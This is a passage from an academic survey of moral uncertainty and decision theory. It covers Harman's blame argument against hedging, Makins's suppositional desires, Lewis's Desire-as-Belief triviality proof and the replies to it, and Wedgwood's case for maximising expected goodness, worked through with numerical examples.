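Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, rejects hedging for a different reason. Harman holds that what a person subjectively ought to do usually depends on her beliefs about the non-moral facts and on which moral theory is *true*. The diner knows that a cow was killed for her steak. If eating it is wrong because animals matter, she ought not to order it, however confident she is that they don't. If animals don't matter, her doubts give her no reason to avoid it.

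Harman's main argument is about blame. A person is to blame for an act only if she subjectively ought not to have done it. If her moral beliefs determined what she subjectively ought to do, then anyone who acted on a false moral view she was certain of would be blameless. In Harman's example, Max kills innocent people because he is convinced that loyalty to his Mafia "family" requires it. Harman thinks he is plainly to blame, and concludes that his moral beliefs can't determine what he subjectively ought to do.

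Another of Harman's examples challenges hedging more directly. A father has promised to teach his daughter to drive, as he taught her twin brother. After listening to a conservative speaker, he has a credence of 0.1 in the view that teaching a woman to drive is gravely wrong. If the wrong is grave enough on that view, hedging requires him to break his promise. Harman thinks he should teach her, and that she would be right to resent it if he refused.

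Tarsney replies that someone can be rational and still deserve blame. For a utilitarian, whether to blame Max depends on the effects of blaming him, which could justify blame even if he was rational. Tarsney also points out that the moral views in these examples are so obviously false that we find it hard to imagine anyone being justified in holding them. We judge differently in Samuel Kerstein's example of Colonel Mikavitch, who is about to be captured and would reveal under torture where several families are hiding. She takes poison because she believes it is her duty. Even if she made some subtle mistake in working out her duty, it would be hard to call her irrational, and her sincere belief seems at least to reduce her blame.

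The father's case is harder to explain away, since he and the diner have the same credences and could have the same stakes. A defender of hedging could reply that the father's evidence doesn't justify a credence of 0.1 in the speaker's view. She would then have to defend a version of hedging based on the credences people ought to have. Harman thinks this version fails too, because people like Max could form their beliefs on the testimony of others they have reason to trust, and would still be to blame for killing.

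Harman also compares moral belief with belief about how to reason. If Mary thinks a bad way of reasoning is good, that doesn't make it rational for her to rely on it. But Harman finds it plausible that someone who reasons well should become slightly less confident in his conclusion if a person he respects tells him his method is bad. This suggests that doubts about how to reason can affect what we ought to think, even if they don't settle it. The diner's moral doubts might affect what she ought to do in the same way.

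### Is there a further "ought"?

Hedden calls the "ought" that takes account of moral uncertainty the *super-subjective ought*, and tentatively argues that we don't need it. We introduced the subjective ought because people often can't know the relevant facts, they need guidance they can use, and those who are ignorant of the facts through no fault of their own are usually blameless. Hedden doubts that any of these reasons extends to moral uncertainty.

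The diner has to order dinner tonight, before she knows whether animals matter. Moral truths may be knowable by reflection alone, in which case she could in principle find out, whereas she might have no way to find out what is in an unmarked bottle. But the firefighter who lost her notecard could also have worked out which door had the highest expected value, given enough time, and she still needed a way to choose without doing so. Similarly, someone betting on whether a very large number is prime should go by the odds, even though the answer follows from arithmetic.

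As for guidance, Hedden accepts that the diner may have good reason to think more about animals. But this is an ordinary reason to investigate an important question, and it doesn't require a special ought. Hedden believes that wanting advice about how to hedge makes her concern fetishistic. Even if moral ignorance excuses people, there need not be an ought that takes account of it. A brutal childhood can partly excuse a violent man, but there is no sense in which he ought to have been violent.

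That point about excuses is fair, but Tarsney thinks the diner can't decide without such an ought. She knows she should follow the true moral theory, but not which theory is true. If she follows the one she finds most likely, her moral beliefs matter after all. Otherwise, she seems to have no reason to choose one meal over the other.

Weatherson replies that rules for moral uncertainty have the same difficulty, because people can be uncertain about the rules too. Suppose an agent divides her credence among three moral theories and faces these options.

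| | Probability of being permissible | Expected moral value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Option B | 0.6 | −8 |
| Option C | 0.5 | −7 |
| Option D | 0.4 | −1 |

My Favourite Option selects B, and maximising expected moral value selects D. Each rule ranks the other's choice last. If the diner is unsure which rule is correct, she might avoid any option that either rule ranks last and take C, which neither recommends. She could doubt that policy as well. Any theory must eventually hold people to a standard they might reject, and Weatherson thinks this standard should concern what is really valuable. Tarsney agrees that we need such a standard, but thinks it should require people to act in line with their beliefs about reasons. This seems the better standard, since the diner can try to meet it without first discovering whether animals matter.

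### What she would want if animals mattered

All of these arguments treat the value of each meal as something that comes from a moral theory. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, proposes using the agent's own desires instead. For each theory, we ask how much she would desire an option *supposing that the theory is true*. Write *d*(*a* | *T*) for the strength of this desire and *p*(*T*) for her credence in the theory. She then maximises:

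expected desirability of *a* = Σ *p*(*T*) *d*(*a* | *T*)

These desires can combine moral commitment with self-interest and anything else she cares about. Suppose the diner has a credence of 0.1 that animals matter, values the steak at 1 if they don't, and values the curry at 0 either way. If she would value the steak at −20 if animals matter, it scores 0.9 − 2 = −1.1 and she orders the curry. If she would value it at only −5, it scores 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and she orders the steak. The two dishes tie at −9.

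This makes stakes easier to compare, because we are comparing one person's desires instead of the scales of different theories. It also covers moral views with no scale, such as the Ten Commandments. They don't assign numbers to lies, but someone can still ask how much she would mind lying if the commandments were binding. Richard Bradley has doubted that we can compare desires under different suppositions. Makins replies that we do this whenever we find a trip to the beach more appealing if it is sunny than if it rains.

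Makins's rule also gives the diner a way to resist theories with extreme stakes. Suppose she has a credence of 1 in 10,000 in a view on which eating the steak has a choiceworthiness of −1,000,000. The steak's expected choiceworthiness is then about −99, so if she maximises expected choiceworthiness, she will skip the steak because of a view she thinks is almost certainly false. Makins's rule has this result only if she would be that strongly opposed to eating the steak supposing the view were true. A philosopher who thinks that moral judgements always provide overriding motivation can't accept this solution, but Makins points out that such a philosopher has little reason to object to high-stakes views having so much influence.

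One might doubt whether the diner's choice now should depend on what she would want if animals mattered. Weatherson, adapting an example from Buchak, describes Annie, who gets slight evidence that her brother has done something horrible. She would no longer value their relationship if he had done it, but for now she values it as much as before. The example shows that our attachments needn't shift with every small change in credence, but not that we should ignore the possibility when we act, since Annie might still hesitate to trust her brother with someone else's safety.

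On Makins's account, the diner can hedge without a separate desire to do right. Supposing that animals matter, she may simply want the cow not to suffer. The account also doesn't require her desires always to match her beliefs about what is good, a requirement that David Lewis argued decision theory can't accommodate. The drawback is that the rule can't require her to care about animals. If she would be just as happy to eat the steak supposing that animals mattered, then under the rule she should order it. Makins accepts this because the rule concerns only *instrumental* rationality, the choice of suitable means to one's ends. We can still criticise her morally for her ends.

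Horton and Ross propose a stricter alternative, on which an agent maximises expected utility relative to *permissible* preferences, meaning those that morality allows her to have. If animals matter, she presumably may not treat killing one as trivial. Suppose that every permissible preference values the steak at −20 or lower if animals matter, and at no more than 1 if they don't. At a credence of 0.1 that animals matter, the steak's expected utility is at most 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, so she must order the curry, even if she would in fact be indifferent to the cow.

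If she could permissibly value the steak as high as −5, some permissible preferences would favour the steak and others the curry. She could then presumably choose either, as long as she chose in line with permissible preferences. We still have to decide how strongly a decent person must object to a grave wrong, compared with how much she may enjoy a steak. But we already make such judgements about people's characters, and we can make them without putting two moral theories on a common scale.

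## Desires that follow beliefs about the good

Makins allows the diner's desires to differ from her beliefs about what is good. The most direct way to model a concern for objective goodness would be to have her desire each thing exactly to the degree that she believes it to be good. David Lewis called the claim that desires match beliefs in this way the *Desire-as-Belief thesis*, and argued that rational agents can't satisfy it.

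In *Desire as belief* (1988), Lewis defends David Hume's view that only desires move us to act. He imagines that your department must choose between two job candidates. Neiss is your affable old friend. Meane is unpleasant but slightly better at philosophy, and you vote for Meane because you believe that this would be good, all things considered. An opponent of Hume will say that your belief moved you to act against your desires. Lewis replies that you also desire to hire the best candidate. This desire is "cold", with none of the enthusiasm of your "warm" desire to have Neiss as a colleague, but cold desires can move us too.

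The opponent might answer that the cold desire is really just the belief. If so, its strength should always match the strength of the belief. Write *V*(*A*) for how much a rational agent desires *A*, on a scale from 0 to 1, *C* for her credence, and *A*° for the proposition that *A* is good. The thesis is then that, for any *A* and whatever she has learned:

*V*(*A*) = *C*(*A*°)

This version treats goodness as all or nothing, though Lewis also gave a similar argument for degrees of goodness.

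### How the proof works

Lewis uses Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which the value of *A* is its evidential expected value, averaged over possible worlds *w*:

*V*(*A*) = Σ *C*(*w* | *A*) *V*(*w*)

Suppose Meane, if appointed, has a 0.8 chance of teaching well, which would be worth 0.9, and a 0.2 chance of teaching badly, which would be worth 0.4. The appointment then has a value of 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.8. When you learn that Meane got the job, these chances stay the same, because they were already conditional on the appointment. So learning that *A* is true doesn't change the value of *A*. This step is called *Invariance*.

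Invariance also requires the value of each world to stay fixed. Lewis defends this by building a complete hypothesis about what is good into each world. In one such world, pain is the only good and we are all about to suffer forever. Lewis gives this world a high value because pain is good there. His opinion that pain is bad only makes him think the world is extremely unlikely.

The thesis must hold both before and after you learn *A*. Your credence that *A* is good is *C*(*A*°) before and *C*(*A*° | *A*) after. Each must equal the value of *A*, which learning *A* doesn't change, so they must equal each other. *A* and "*A* is good" must therefore be probabilistically independent, and they must stay independent whatever else you learn.

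Suppose you have a credence of 0.5 that Meane will get the job and a credence of 0.5 that this would be good, and that the two are independent. Learning only that at least one of them is true is enough to make them dependent.

| | Credence before | Credence after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meane gets the job, and this is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane gets the job, and this isn't good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane doesn't get the job, but it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
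| Meane doesn't get the job, and it wouldn't be good | 1/4 | 0 |
| **Total credence that the appointment is good** | **1/2** | **2/3** |
| **The same, given that Meane gets the job** | **1/2** | **1/2** |

The news eliminates only the fourth case, so your credence that the appointment is good rises to 2/3. But the first two cases are still equally likely, so your credence that it is good, given that Meane gets the job, is still 1/2. According to the thesis, you should now desire the appointment to degree 2/3, and to degree 1/2 once you hear that it has happened. Jeffrey's formula doesn't allow the change from 2/3 to 1/2.

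Loosening the thesis so that desires only roughly match beliefs doesn't help, because the gap between them can be large, as Hájek and Pettit (2004) note in *Desire Beyond Belief*. If both credences start at 0.01, for example, the same news raises your credence that the appointment is good to about 0.50, but your credence that it is good given that it is made stays at 0.01.

### What the result rules out

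Lewis's proof allows desires to match beliefs at a single moment, as yours did before the news. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, suggests the worry is that the least information could destroy this match. Graham Oddie has argued that an ideal person would keep her desires in harmony with her beliefs about the good. If Lewis is right, she couldn't do this while updating her beliefs in the standard way.

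The result is a problem whether value is objective or subjective. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, point out that "*A* is good" could also mean that *A* would satisfy the agent's own considered desires. The proof would be the same on that reading. It rules out only one exact relationship between desires and beliefs about the good, and leaves open whether those beliefs should influence desires in other ways.

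That relationship has another problem, which doesn't depend on Invariance. Suppose two of your friends fall overboard. You are 99 per cent sure that it would be good to save the first, and equally sure about the second. You think saving both would be twice as desirable as saving one, so you are indifferent between saving one for certain and an even chance of saving both or neither. If saving neither has a value of 0, the thesis implies that your credence that saving both would be good is 1.98, which is impossible because credence can't exceed 1. Bradley and Stefánsson add that with six friends in the water, your credence that it would be good to save any particular one could be no higher than 1/6.

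The thesis fails here because it measures how *sure* you are that something is good, not how good you think it is. The rule of choosing whatever is most likely to be best has the same flaw, which is why Jill would risk John's life by following it.

### Ways to keep the match

One response is to reject Invariance. Stefánsson (2014), in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*, observes that Jeffrey himself accepted a thesis that implies it. But Bradley and Stefánsson argue that Invariance conflicts with the usual understanding of value in Jeffrey's theory, as how welcome a piece of news would be. Something you already know isn't news, so its value is 0. Suppose surviving the day is worth 1,000 more to you than dying. If your credence that you will survive is 0.5, news that you will is worth 500. If your credence is 0.999, the news is worth only 1, and if you are already certain, it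 is worth nothing.

This blocks Lewis's proof, but the thesis then implies that you should think survival less good the surer you are of it. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that only the point from which you measure the value of possible worlds has to change, not your ranking of them. This defends the mathematics well, but someone who cares about objective goodness could measure value from a fixed point instead. If the values of worlds then stay fixed, Jeffrey's formula implies Invariance again.

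Hájek and Pettit leave Invariance alone and let the meaning of "good" depend on the agent's state of mind. For example, if calling something good means that you approve of it, "the appointment is good" might express a different proposition after the news about Meane changes your attitudes, and your credence in that new proposition might match your desire. Lewis thought this would be too easy a victory. It also makes disagreement puzzling, since we can both be right when you approve of Meane's appointment and I disapprove. Hájek and Pettit answer that if we assume our minds work alike, a difference in our attitudes suggests that one of us has gone wrong, which gives us something to discuss. Even so, a person who wants to know whether the appointment is really good isn't asking whether she approves of it.

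Their proposal for "right" is closer to what she wants. If the right act is the one with the highest expected goodness by the agent's own credences, as in Jackson's account of Jill, goodness can remain objective. But Jill is certain that drug A is right in this sense and that B and C aren't. If her desires matched these beliefs, she would desire A to degree 1 and the others to degree 0, however small A's lead in expected value. Her desires would therefore not reflect how much was at stake.

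Huw Price proposed matching desire with a *conditional* belief, so that *V*(*A*) = *C*(*A*° | *A*). In the example, *C*(*A*° | *A*) stays at 1/2 throughout. In *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, Campbell (2017) reconstructs Lewis's reply that the proposal amounts to *V*(*A*) = *C*(*G* | *A*), where *G* is the proposition that something objectively good happens. Every rational agent would then have to aim at the same *G*, so two people with the same evidence and the same starting credences couldn't rationally want different things. Lewis didn't try to refute this view, but thought it much stronger than the one he was discussing. Campbell replies that *G* could differ between agents.

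The problem that troubled Lewis is less serious if we only want to model one person who cares about objective goodness, because she can aim at *G* without claiming that everyone must. But her desires will follow evidential expected value, so in Schwarz's version of Newcomb's problem, where the boxes contain medicine, she will want to take one box even though she knows that taking both would save 1,000 more people.

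This suggests using causal expected value instead, as Byrne and Hájek (1997) do in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*. Invariance then fails for a better reason, so Lewis's original proof doesn't apply. If you learn that you will take both boxes, you expect the opaque one to be empty, which lowers the causal expected value of taking both.

Williams shows that the same problem arises in two common versions of causal decision theory. In one, your credence in an outcome on the supposition that you act equals the outcome's objective chance given the act, if you know that chance. Supposing the same act twice has no more effect than supposing it once, and the argument can use this fact in place of Invariance. For someone who knows all the chances, *A* and "*A* is good" must then be independent in the chances. A change in the chances that rules out both being false makes them dependent,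 just as the news about Meane did for credences.

A third version escapes by relying on what would happen if you acted, but Williams thinks following it would lead to terrible choices. Suppose you can either have one sweet or play a game with the devil, tossing a coin a great many times. If you play, you get two sweets unless every toss lands heads, in which case you go to hell. On some theories of counterfactuals, it is true that the coin *wouldn't* land heads every time. Hell then gets no weight under this version, so you should play. Causal versions of the simple thesis also don't help with the friends in the water.

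In *Desire-as-belief revisited*, Bradley and List (2009) preserve the match between desires and beliefs about the good by separating facts from values. They treat each possible world as a complete set of non-evaluative facts paired with a complete set of truths about value. If your credences about facts are independent of your credences about value, learning a fact never changes your mind about what is good. The thesis then holds for factual propositions such as "Meane gets the job", as long as you learn only facts. The troublesome news was partly about value, so this restricted thesis doesn't cover it. Williams has a related doubt about whether every proposition is something a person could learn on its own.

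The drawback of the independence assumption is that no fact can ever be evidence about value. Suppose the other members of the department are excellent judges. If they choose Meane, you should become more confident that Meane's appointment is good, but the assumption rules this out. Bradley and List accept that facts and values may be correlated, but argue that Invariance is then implausible. It would not be surprising if your evaluation of the appointment changed when you learned that it had happened.

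### Matching desire with expected goodness

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, offers a simpler solution, which is that a rational person desires something to the degree that she *expects* goodness from it. Let *G*<sub>*i*</sub> be the proposition that the world is good to degree *i*. Then:

*V*(*A*) = Σ *i* × *C*(*G*<sub>*i*</sub> | *A*)

Suppose that Meane's appointment makes the world good to degree 10 if it is good, and to degree 2 otherwise. Given the appointment, these outcomes are equally likely, so its value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. Learning that at least one of the two propositions is true raises your overall credence that the appointment is good to 2/3, but it doesn't change this value. The case of the friends in the water isn't a problem either, because saving both can produce twice as much goodness as saving one.

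Bradley and Stefánsson show that this thesis follows from Jeffrey's formula if we group worlds by how good they are. The thesis can also cover uncertainty about value itself. The diner's calculation of the steak's expected choiceworthiness has the same form, if she can put both moral views on one scale. Two-boxers can use a version that replaces the conditional credences with causal ones. Broome thinks that Humeans and their opponents can both accept the thesis, because they can still disagree about whether people's desires ultimately determine how good a world is.

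This comes closest to what an agent who cares about objective goodness should want, but it gives up part of the original idea. Her desire for Meane's appointment now depends on her beliefs about how good the whole world would be, and no longer matches her belief *that the appointment is good*. Williams notes that it is natural to want more than this, since people seem to be moved by thoughts such as "giving money to this charity is good".

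The expectation thesis may have its own consistency problems. According to Nissan-Rozen's *A triviality result for the “Desire by Necessity” thesis*, the expectation thesis is compatible with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases. Bradley and Stefánsson also find that when value means news value, the thesis is consistent only if the propositions *G*<sub>*i*</sub> change as the agent learns. Measuring goodness from a fixed point avoids the second problem, because learning *A* then changes neither side of the equation.

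Oddie connects desire with goodness differently. In *Value, Reality and Desire*, desires can differ from beliefs about goodness, but not from *experiences* of goodness. On this view, desires are fallible, like perceptions, and depend on a person's perspective. This fits the case where you still want Neiss as a colleague while believing that Meane should get the job. But it makes desire evidence about the good, which you may need to correct before you act, as you would correct for an optical illusion.

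### Wedgwood's case for expected goodness

Broome's thesis concerns what a rational person desires, and Wedgwood makes a similar claim about what a rational person chooses. In *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, Wedgwood argues that a rational choice maximises expected goodness rather than expected utility, where utility measures the agent's preferences. To support this, Wedgwood considers three accounts of what a preference is.

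If preferring something means *liking* it more, preferences won't form a consistent ranking, because likings respond to only some of the considerations that matter to a choice. You can like a man's company because he is witty and dislike it because he is callous, and this isn't irrational.

Wedgwood objects to the idea that preferring one thing to another means being ready to choose it when those are the alternatives, because a rational choice can depend on what else is available. Suppose you can join the army or the church and neither career is better, so you may choose either. If the army then offers a second post that pays $500 a year more but is otherwise the same, you should rule out the original army post but not the church. By this definition, you now prefer the church to the original post, although you didn't before. A utility function can't represent this change, because it gives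 each option a single number whatever the alternatives are.

The remaining possibility is that a preference is a *judgement about value*. On this view, you prefer whichever option has the higher expected goodness. Preferring A to B can't just mean thinking that A is probably better, since Sepielli's example of the certain 99 showed that the option that is probably better can be the wrong one to choose. Preferences that follow expected goodness are automatically transitive and satisfy the other conditions of coherence. Wedgwood concludes that they are also redundant, since expected goodness already explains the choice.

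The argument avoids Lewis's result because it doesn't equate the strength of a desire with a credence. It is less clear what kind of goodness we should maximise. Wedgwood accepts that someone can rationally take 100 units of an ordinary good for certain over an even chance of 0 or 201, although the gamble averages 100.5. The quantity we maximise must therefore differ from the amount of the good, and Wedgwood calls it choiceworthiness. If 0 units have a choiceworthiness of 0, 201 units must have less than twice the choiceworthiness of 100 for the cautious choice to maximise it. Choiceworthiness therefore allows for caution, but we can't work it out from the amount of good alone. We must already know something about which gambles are rational, much as von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities depend on which gambles the agent prefers.

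### The Humean answer

A Humean can reply that rationality requires only coherence. In *Desire as belief II* (1996), Lewis takes reason to be the faculty that regulates belief. He thinks we use the word loosely when we call people reasonable because their desires are moderate and fair-minded. In the strict sense, an agent's actions should serve whatever she values, according to her credences. Her preferences should also fit together, for instance by being transitive, but they needn't follow what is good.

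Daniel Hausman describes preferences as total evaluations, which take account of everything the agent considers relevant. Wedgwood suspects that these are just value judgements. But someone can apparently weigh everything she considers relevant and still prefer what she believes to be worse. A smoker may believe that it would be better, all things considered, to quit, yet prefer to go on smoking. A Humean can call her rational if her preferences are consistent. Under Makins's rule, a diner who wouldn't care about the cow even supposing that animals mattered is likewise rational. On Wedgwood's view, the smoker is irrational if quitting has the higher expected choiceworthiness given her own beliefs.

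The two views agree about someone who already wants what is good and whose preferences follow her expectations of it. Her utilities rank her options in the same order as their expected goodness, so a Humean can allow her to care about objective goodness as much as she likes. The views disagree about whether she *must* care. Wedgwood asks why our preferences should have any authority over us if we can resist them. The Humean answer is that we resist one preference only by acting on another, as you do when your cold desire to hire the best candidate overcomes your warm desire to hire Neiss. Someone who lacked the cold desire could then vote for Neiss without being irrational, while sincerely believing that Meane's appointment would be better, all things considered. This is the hardest part of the Humean view to accept, because if she asked herself why she was voting for what she believed to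 be the worse result, her only answer would be that she wanted to.
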